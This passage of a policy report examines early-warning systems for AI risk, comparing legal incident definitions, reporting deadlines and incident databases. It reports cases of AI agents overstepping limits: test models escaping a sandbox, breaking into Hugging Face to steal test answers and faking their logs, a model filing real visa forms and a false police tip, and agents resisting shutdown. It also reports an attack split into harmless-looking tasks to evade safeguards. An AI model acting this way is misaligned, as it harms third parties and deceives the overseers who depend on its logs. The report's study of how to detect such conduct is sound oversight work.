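# Global early-warning systems for AI risk: the data they need, reporting incentives and gaming

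## What an early-warning system is and what it would watch for in AI

An early-warning system gathers signs of danger, interprets them, and alerts people who can act before harm occurs or spreads. Governments run such systems for floods, tsunamis, and epidemics. A system for artificial intelligence (AI) would gather signs from the companies that develop AI models, the businesses and people who use them, and the many countries where the models run.

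### Four parts, any of which can fail

Disaster planners divide a warning system into four parts. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's glossary entry *Early warning system* lists these as knowing the risk, monitoring the hazard, issuing warnings from an official source, and being prepared to respond. It adds that a failure in one part could cause the whole system to fail. The World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning system* rates the four parts as equally important and says that a system is effective only if people act on its warnings.

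Valencia, in eastern Spain, had most of the first two parts in place on 29 October 2024. The national weather service issued its highest flood alert at 07:36, according to Context's *Spain floods expose flaws in Europe's early warning systems*. The regional government, which was responsible for alerting people's phones, did not do so until 20:11, though the emergency committee had been meeting since 17:00. By then people were trapped in flooded streets and garages, and 233 people died, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). Ferrer (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?*, reports the investigating judge's view that there was no technical reason for the delay, because once the order came, a technician working from home needed only 2 minutes and 36 seconds to cancel an older draft and send the final text. El Periódico's *El funcionario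 clave en el Cecopi achaca el retraso del Es Alert* (2026) reports that an official who was in the room said people wanted to tell the mayors first, doubted whether the law let them restrict movement, and feared being alarmist. The official also said that the river authority sent word very late about the ravine that flooded, so monitoring may have failed too. The courts have not yet decided who, if anyone, is criminally responsible.

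A warning can fail even when it reaches people. Context reports that of those who received one before the German floods of 2021, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% said they did not know how to protect themselves. A climate-risk expert at the European Environment Agency blamed the wider failure that year on split responsibilities between institutions and limits on sharing data, problems that will also arise with AI.

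### Three things it is easily confused with

A warning system is built from records of past accidents, but those records can be complete, accurate and carefully indexed without anyone receiving a warning from them.

A forecast gives odds over a period. The US Geological Survey draws the line clearly for earthquakes in USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. It puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years at 60%, which is a good reason to strengthen buildings and no help at all in deciding when to get under a table. An earthquake early warning goes out after the earthquake has started, and reaches people seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking does. The agency also says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. So a warning does not require a prediction; it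 requires a signal that travels faster than the harm. That is encouraging for AI, where prediction is poor, though it helps only with dangers that begin somewhere before they arrive everywhere. (Usage varies: the UNDRR entry counts forecasting as part of the system and speaks of action in advance of the event.)

Safety tests can inform an early-warning system but cannot replace it. A test examines one product, usually before release, under conditions the tester chose. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that such tests cannot fully predict what happens after release, because risk depends on how people use a system and what they connect it to. For example, giving a model access to other software can extend its abilities in ways the test never covered. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,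 Clare et al., 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

### Some terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out actions by itself, and the agent issues a command to delete the appointment list. If the list is deleted, that is an incident, and if a permission setting blocks the command, it is a near miss. The fault is the same in both cases, but because the near miss harms nobody, the hospital can learn from it without losing the list and can also easily keep it quiet.

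An indicator is a measured quantity that people watch because they think it changes with risk, though somebody has to show that this link holds. A leading indicator changes before the harm, as the height of the river upstream does before a flood. A lagging indicator, such as the number of people drowned, changes afterward.

Exposure is how much people use an AI system, measured in miles, sessions or tasks. Incident counts mean little without it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, wrote that over a billion people were using conversational AI each week. Both figures are rough lower bounds. But if use had grown by about 40% between them, incidents would have grown by as much even if no system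 had become more dangerous.

Ground truth is an independent, more complete record for checking a data source. Context reports that after the Valencia flood the authorities counted people as missing only if relatives had supplied biological samples, so the list left out anyone with no family to come forward. Checking it against a register of residents would have exposed the gap. Most AI harms have no obvious equivalent of that register.

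### Why AI is hard to watch

A government can install its own gauge in a river, but it needs the company's permission to install monitoring in a commercial AI model. The UN panel observes that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Information about use is also scattered, and Stein and colleagues trace who holds it. One company may develop a model, a second may host it on its servers and a third may build the application. For example, the French developer Mistral's Large model runs on Microsoft's cloud, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The application's maker receives the usage data. The host also processes it, but under an expectation of privacy. Someone who is harmed may not know about either company. With open-weight models,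 which anyone can download and run, there may be no company that can see how the model is used.

The same model also runs in many countries and products at once, so a single fault can appear in otherwise unrelated places, often far from anyone able to recognise it. The UN panel gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with 7 to 9 million speakers. Machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse or patient might notice the error, but an English-speaking safety team on another continent probably would not. The panel says the evidence on AI's impacts is concentrated in rich, English-language settings.

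AI capabilities also change faster than the rivers that flood gauges monitor. According to the panel, the best score on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known security flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. By the end of that year, an analyst's baseline for the earlier systems would have been out of date.

The hardest problem is that there are no past cases of the worst harms people fear from AI, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Seismologists normally estimate the probability of an earthquake from the average rate of past ones. Where a fault has no recorded history, USGS explains, they can estimate how fast it slips and how many years it would take to build up enough slip for an earthquake of a given size. That works because they understand the physics connecting slip to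 earthquakes. There is no agreed equivalent of slip for AI. The UN panel says that the expertise needed for AI-assisted biological attacks is falling, while the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

These difficulties add up to what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, but evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive too late to use. Bengio and colleagues also note that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The dilemma is an argument about timing rather than a measured result, and it is more serious for some kinds of harm than for others. When harm builds up from many small cases, waiting allows more of it to occur but the evidence does come, whereas the first clear evidence of a single catastrophe may be the catastrophe itself. A warning system does not remove the dilemma, but it can match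 the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence justifies a phone call or an inspection long before anyone could justify a ban.

### Which dangers leave public traces

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It makes sense for an early-warning system to track AI agents that act outside their instructions separately from other malfunctions, because the evidence about them comes from different sources.

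Some kinds of AI misuse are more visible than others. A deepfake, a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person, often works only if people see it. Researchers cited by the UN panel found 82 deepfakes that impersonated public figures, across 38 countries, in the year to July 2024. Fraud has a victim, but the victim may never learn that AI wrote the message. Much of the evidence that cyberattackers use AI comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen leaves no public evidence until it is too late to prevent harm. Even for scams and intimate imagery, where there are many individual cases, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

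Malfunctions tend to become public when someone is harmed badly enough to complain or sue. The UN panel describes lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots contributed to suicides, and one mother described her son's last exchanges with a chatbot in testimony to the US Congress. Most failures have no one to report them in this way. For example, reportedly one in four chatbot conversations touches on health or wellness, but if a patient follows bad advice and gets worse, the medical notes are unlikely to mention a chatbot.

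An AI agent that breaks its instructions leaves evidence mainly in logs that belong to the developer or the business running it. According to the UN panel, there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, cases of agents not following them are accumulating, and in laboratory settings AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Near misses, in which such an action fails or an engineer reverses it in time, would be most useful to a warning system, but outsiders hear about them only if the company discloses them.

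Slow, diffuse harms may leave no event to report. The panel summarises a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but those who relied on it underperformed when the researchers assessed them later. A school that tracked only practice scores would have seen them rise while learning suffered. Detecting such harm requires repeated surveys and official statistics, and these can conflict. US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel acknowledges that existing evidence on AI's effects on individuals and societies consists of snapshots and misses how those effects build up over time.

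### From event to action

A sign of any danger has to pass through the same steps before it does any good: event, detection, report, record, interpretation, warning and response. The Tigrinya mistranslation, if it happened in a clinic, would have to pass through each of them.

1. Event: the application tells a patient that the drip contains insecticide.
2. Detection: somebody who reads both languages notices.
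3. Report: that person tells someone outside the clinic.
4. Record: the recipient writes it down where others can find it, and names the model involved.
5. Interpretation: an analyst works out whether this is one bad sentence or a fault in a model that other medical applications also use.
6. Warning: the analyst alerts those clinics and the developer.
7. Response: the clinics stop using the translation for treatment instructions, or the developer repairs it.

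The chain is fragile because every step must succeed. Suppose each of the six steps after the event has an 80% chance of succeeding if the previous step did. The chance that an event leads to any response is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An analyst who never made mistakes would raise this only to 33%. The reporting probability is the chance that an event enters the data at all, and it depends on the first three steps, from detection to record. Here it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so even the best analyst would never see almost half of all events.

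The chance that the whole system works is the product of the chances that each step works. Each step also adds delay, starting with the reporting delay, which is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. In Valencia, the argument over the wording of the warning took about three hours, which was all the time available.

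## Which events must be reported

The definition of a reportable event limits which reports a warning system can count on receiving. Companies also volunteer information about failures that no law covers, and much of what the public learned about rogue AI agents in 2026 came out that way, but such disclosures depend on goodwill. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observed that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. There still isn't one, and the main disagreement is over whether an incident must have harmed someone.

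### The official definitions

Many bodies borrow their definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other definitions. The OECD defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. These definitions provide a shared vocabulary but do not require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

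The EU's AI Act creates real duties, but for a narrower category of events. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not qualify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, while amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponed requirements include keeping logs, so for now a provider may have to report an incident without having had to keep the records that would explain it.

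Article 55(1)(c) sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice are the most capable models. These providers must report to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, including a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. This is the EU duty that matters most to frontier developers, because a general-purpose model becomes a high-risk system only when somebody uses it for a purpose the Act lists.

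California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
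- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

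New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, signed in March 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition instead. Developers must report within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, whereas New York's starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one occurred (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company in New York therefore could not delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

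Three US federal agencies took a different approach in October 2026: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 16 October they issued voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. (The agencies write "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.)

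The federal definition does not depend on harm, but it covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them by emptying a bank account, the agencies do not treat that as a control incident. A security company's co-founder objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The exclusion makes sense for studying whether agents obey their operators. But the account holder loses the same money whether or not an attacker directed the agent, so a warning system would also need reports of such attacks, under a separate label.

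| Definition | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident and hazard | Nobody has to | None | None | Shared vocabulary |
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also built the underlying general-purpose model | In force |
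| EU serious incident, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code adds deadlines | AI Office | In force |
| California critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
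| New York critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Federal control incident and near miss | Organisations training or testing capable agents | None | NIST and NSA centres | Voluntary |

Federal practice may become stricter. In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

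### Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment with no open route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a way out, reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

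Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's account followed. According to Mission Local (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board inside OpenAI's systems and around 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined. OpenAI limited these outside investigations. The investigators could study only an 18-day period, though the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or response had worked.

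At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out most of the definition. KQED says the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Agents that fake their logs are arguably deceiving their developer. If so, whether the breach had to be reported depends on whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute's list of definitions does not explain. A developer could read the phrase either way, and the developer makes the first decision about whether to report.

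*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research institute GovAI, reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But it also notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Neither those rules nor California's law, whose mandatory scheme did not cover the event, guaranteed that other developers would learn from it.

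### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

Anthropic disclosed two smaller cases in October. In one, the company had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

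In the other case, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

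Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 had passed before Anthropic knew about it. If the tip had been reportable, a notice sent on 7 October would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about six days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days, because both depend on what the developer already knows. A short deadline therefore does little for a warning system if developers are slow to look for incidents. TechRadar's writer describes a similar delay, saying that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

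As worded, SB 53 did not require a report of either case, but they fit the federal definition much better. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble a control incident, since the operator had limited the task to a practice environment and the model went beyond it. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The model broke no explicit rule about forms, but the definition also covers implicit limits, and it is hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic intended an example task to include giving false evidence to the police. Whether the action was "significant" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic said that this incident and the others it had identified caused minimal real-world impact.

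### The argument for near misses

GovAI's brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases only from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures. None of the cases became public through mandatory reporting, although several jurisdictions already required it.

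Whether an event is a near miss or an incident often depends on something outside the AI system, such as the spam filter in the Philadelphia case. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes another example, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but if a less careful one had accepted, the same behaviour would have caused a reportable harm. If the aim is to learn how agents behave, a rule that counts incidents but ignores near misses discards evidence for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

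Near misses should also be more common than the harms they resemble, so a pattern among them can show up sooner. This matters most for the worst dangers, which have no past cases to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries include near-miss monitoring in their systems for detecting danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The argument for reporting AI near misses therefore relies on analogy and a handful of episodes, and nobody has yet shown that near-miss reports collected nationally predict AI harm.

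The case for covering training and testing is, if anything, stronger. The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the homicide tip all happened while developers were testing or otherwise running models internally. Companies run their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. New kinds of failure are therefore likely to appear there first, and a reporting duty that began at release would start too late to catch them. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications or the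 homicide tip.

Any law on near misses would also have to specify which outcome the event nearly caused. GovAI and most safety researchers use the term for an event that nearly caused harm, while the federal agencies use it for one that nearly became a loss of control. The visa applications were apparently a control incident under the federal definition and a near miss under the ordinary one. A total of "near misses" reported under both definitions would be meaningless.

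### The risk of burying the receiver

Broader reporting duties produce more reports that someone must review. Sidhu and colleagues describe this problem inside companies, where automated monitors raise so many alerts that staff spend much of their time checking them. They expect balancing sensitivity against workload to become harder as AI systems grow. A government office would face the same problem with fewer engineers. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

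In the UK tests, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests a year would have about 800 runs to report. The rate does not carry over to ordinary products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. But the developers who test most harshly will find the most failures, and a duty to report them all would overwhelm the office with results that the tests were designed to produce. It might also discourage hard testing. California's exclusion of tests designed to elicit deception is a reasonable response to both problems, even if its boundary is unclear.

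One reply is that reporting duties can vary with severity, as the EU's deadlines already do. A breach of another company's systems could require a report within days, while actions that the developer's own controls blocked could go into a periodic summary with counts and a few examples. California's reporting channel could serve as a model, since large frontier developers already send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Another reply is to require a report when a model's actions reach outside the test, for example when it contacts a real police department, even if the consequences are minor. Misbehaving inside a closed exercise would count as a test result. This rule would cover all three cases above but exclude most of what happens in a laboratory.

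So far the volume of known cases also looks manageable. TechRadar's writer counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation from four developers between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. One small team could read 80 reports in four months. But the known cases are mostly ones that companies chose to disclose, and a legal duty would bring in more, including many that lawyers would submit just to be safe.

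The objection is a good one against a duty that treats every event alike, but much weaker against a graded duty. However, no government has yet tried a graded duty for AI near misses, and the grading needs skilled people. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It puts at least as much emphasis on the risk of too little information, and says the state will need to ensure that it receives enough about serious incidents. Too little information seems the more pressing problem after a summer in which the best-known AI incident in the world fell below the state's threshold.

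### Harms without a single event

All of these duties assume that an identifiable system caused an event at a particular time, but some harms come from several systems interacting. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming one system and one occurrence. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without anyone agreeing to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacting to one another erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. In each case, every program may have worked as its owner intended, so there is no obvious company to file a report.

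Other harms come from many small events. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-linked attackers had divided a large cyberattack into innocuous-looking tasks, which its model Claude carried out without information about their purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that none of these tasks on its own would clearly have been reportable under the draft guidelines.

The wording of a definition can affect whether it covers harm spread over many events. The OECD's includes a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", so it can cover such harm as well as harm from a single event. The EU's refers to "an AI system". California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the damage to arise "from a single incident". Suppose a frontier model, acting with no human oversight, defrauded a million people of slightly more than $1,000 each. The losses would pass the $1 billion threshold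 if the frauds counted as one incident, but not if each counted separately. The statute does not specify how to count them.

Better wording would help only partly, because the company with the duty to report may be unable to observe the harm. A fuel retailer sees its own prices, but to detect collusion among algorithms, a regulator with market data has to compare prices across the market. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that where the harm falls on scattered individuals, detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though these were technical faults that engineers were actively watching for.

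Such reports are secondary in official channels. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured route in the draft EU guidelines for users, researchers or civil society to submit them. In California, both developers and the public can submit reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But under the statute, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, and the public can report only critical safety incidents. To use the portal, someone who received harmful medical advice from a chatbot would have to establish that a frontier model had lost control or caused a catastrophe.

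### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or several. Depending on the unit, the following three cases amount to 3 incidents or more than 17,000. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications, in two separate months, apparently because of one fault. The UK tests were one exercise with 10 affected runs and 19 unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face breach was one intrusion that about 700 agents carried out in more than 17,000 steps.

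Counting incidents by cause shows how many faults need fixing, but it gives a fault that recurred 20 times the same weight as one that occurred once. Counting by occurrence reflects how often people were exposed to a fault, though a single faulty program could then dominate the statistics. A developer could also make its own record look better by grouping failures together, or a rival's look worse by splitting them up. If each report identifies the fault once and lists every known occurrence with its date, analysts can count either way.

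Incident reports under California's mechanism include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. That would be enough for a single dramatic event. For something like the visa applications, the report would include the number of repetitions and the gap between May and August only if the developer chose to put them in the description. The state's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so outsiders will not be able to recount the cases.

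## Incident databases and the search for public traces

Most of what outsiders can look up about AI incidents comes from databases that no law requires anyone to contribute to. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), where people submit news stories and editors turn them into records, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to read the news every day. In the spring of 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Both have worldwide coverage, so the sixfold gap in incidents must come mostly from how they find, define and merge cases.

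### How a news story becomes an AIID record

Contributors usually come across an article about an incident and submit it, but some search more actively, with keyword alerts or with translation software for stories in other languages. AIID calls the submitted article a report. An editor then decides whether the report supports an incident, which is a separate record with its own number, title and short description.

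*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions: whether a specific event happened, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

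An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power would count, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually wouldn't. The hospital agent whose delete command was blocked by a permission setting would therefore probably stay out of the database, although most safety researchers would call the event a near miss. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia is more likely to qualify, because the spam filter that caught it belonged to the police.

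Editors also normally exclude errors that occurred only in testing, demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used, and service outages, even when many users complain. Some of this material goes into a second class, "issues", which covers harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue because they did not meet the definition of an incident.

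To avoid duplicates, editors search existing records for the system, the place, the name of any court case and distinctive phrases. They add later articles, lawsuits and investigations about the same event to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry months later, AIID still has one incident. AIID calls a new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm a "variant". The rules also let editors keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, and another for a single episode within it. This helps people search the database, but anyone who adds up the records will count some harm twice.

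Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1,627 by September 2026, according to its *AI agent systems* page. The database may list fewer incidents than that, because editors retire numbers when they merge records.

Two other collections overlap with AIID. Curators also compile AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by hand, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that they accept controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's records. The labels cover the kind of risk, the severity of the harm, whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They make AIID much easier to analyse, but the tracker misses whatever AIID misses, so a trend that appears in both is no stronger evidence than a trend in AIID alone.

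### How the OECD's software reads the news

The OECD monitor does most of this work without editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The OECD takes the groups that mention AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
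3. The models then label each article in a group separately, and the group takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that started out as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and a set of tags from three articles, which the software picks according to how their outlets rank in their own countries.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

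The vote in the third step is less reliable than it looks. News outlets often rewrite the same agency story, so three articles that agree may share a single source.

The software also stops adding articles to an event after four days, a window that covers the peak of media interest. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. The inquiry into the robotaxi would therefore probably become a second entry in the OECD monitor, while AIID would add it to the original entry. The monitor's daily output is unclear, since the OECD gives it as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

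The OECD's 2026 entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* shows what the method produces. It resulted from press coverage of complaints by several software developers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The AI-written summary attributes the deletions to reports by developers, but the explanation of the label treats them as established. It classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard on the grounds that the harm has occurred and the AI's role was pivotal. The tags list the harm as economic or property damage, the affected parties as consumers and businesses, and the system's task as "content generation".

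The incident label is reasonable if the complaints are true, but the published method does not include contacting the developers or looking at their logs. The task tag is close to useless because the model did its damage by running commands, and a researcher searching for agents that take actions could easily miss the entry. The entry also combines an unknown number of separate losses, so it cannot be used to count affected users.

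### What outbreak detection adds

Epidemiologists have searched informal reports for signs of outbreaks since the 1990s. ProMED is an expert-moderated email list where doctors and others share reports. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) and the World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) use software to scan news and other public sources, and human analysts assess the results.

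These systems have caught important outbreaks early. GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of a respiratory outbreak in November 2002, and ProMED published a query about deaths in Guangzhou on 10 February 2003, a day before China's health ministry reported the outbreak, later named SARS, to the WHO. On 30 December 2019, ProMED asked for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and EIOS picked up the message the next day. But they missed the start of the West African Ebola epidemic because there were no public reports to find. The first patient probably fell ill in a Guinean village in December 2013, and public reports appeared only in March 2014.

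The OECD monitor shares that weakness, and it also lacks the verification process used in public health. Once the WHO has a signal, it can ask the government concerned to verify it, and the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. A laboratory can then identify the pathogen. ProMED's message about Wuhan was a question, and it was useful because someone else had the power to get an answer. Nobody has to reply to the OECD about an AI incident, and the monitor's published method ends once the incident is labelled and added to the database.

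### Looking for scheming on social media

Some researchers now look for incidents themselves instead of waiting for journalists to report them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction to stop. Their evidence came from conversations that users had shared as screenshots or links to the chat.

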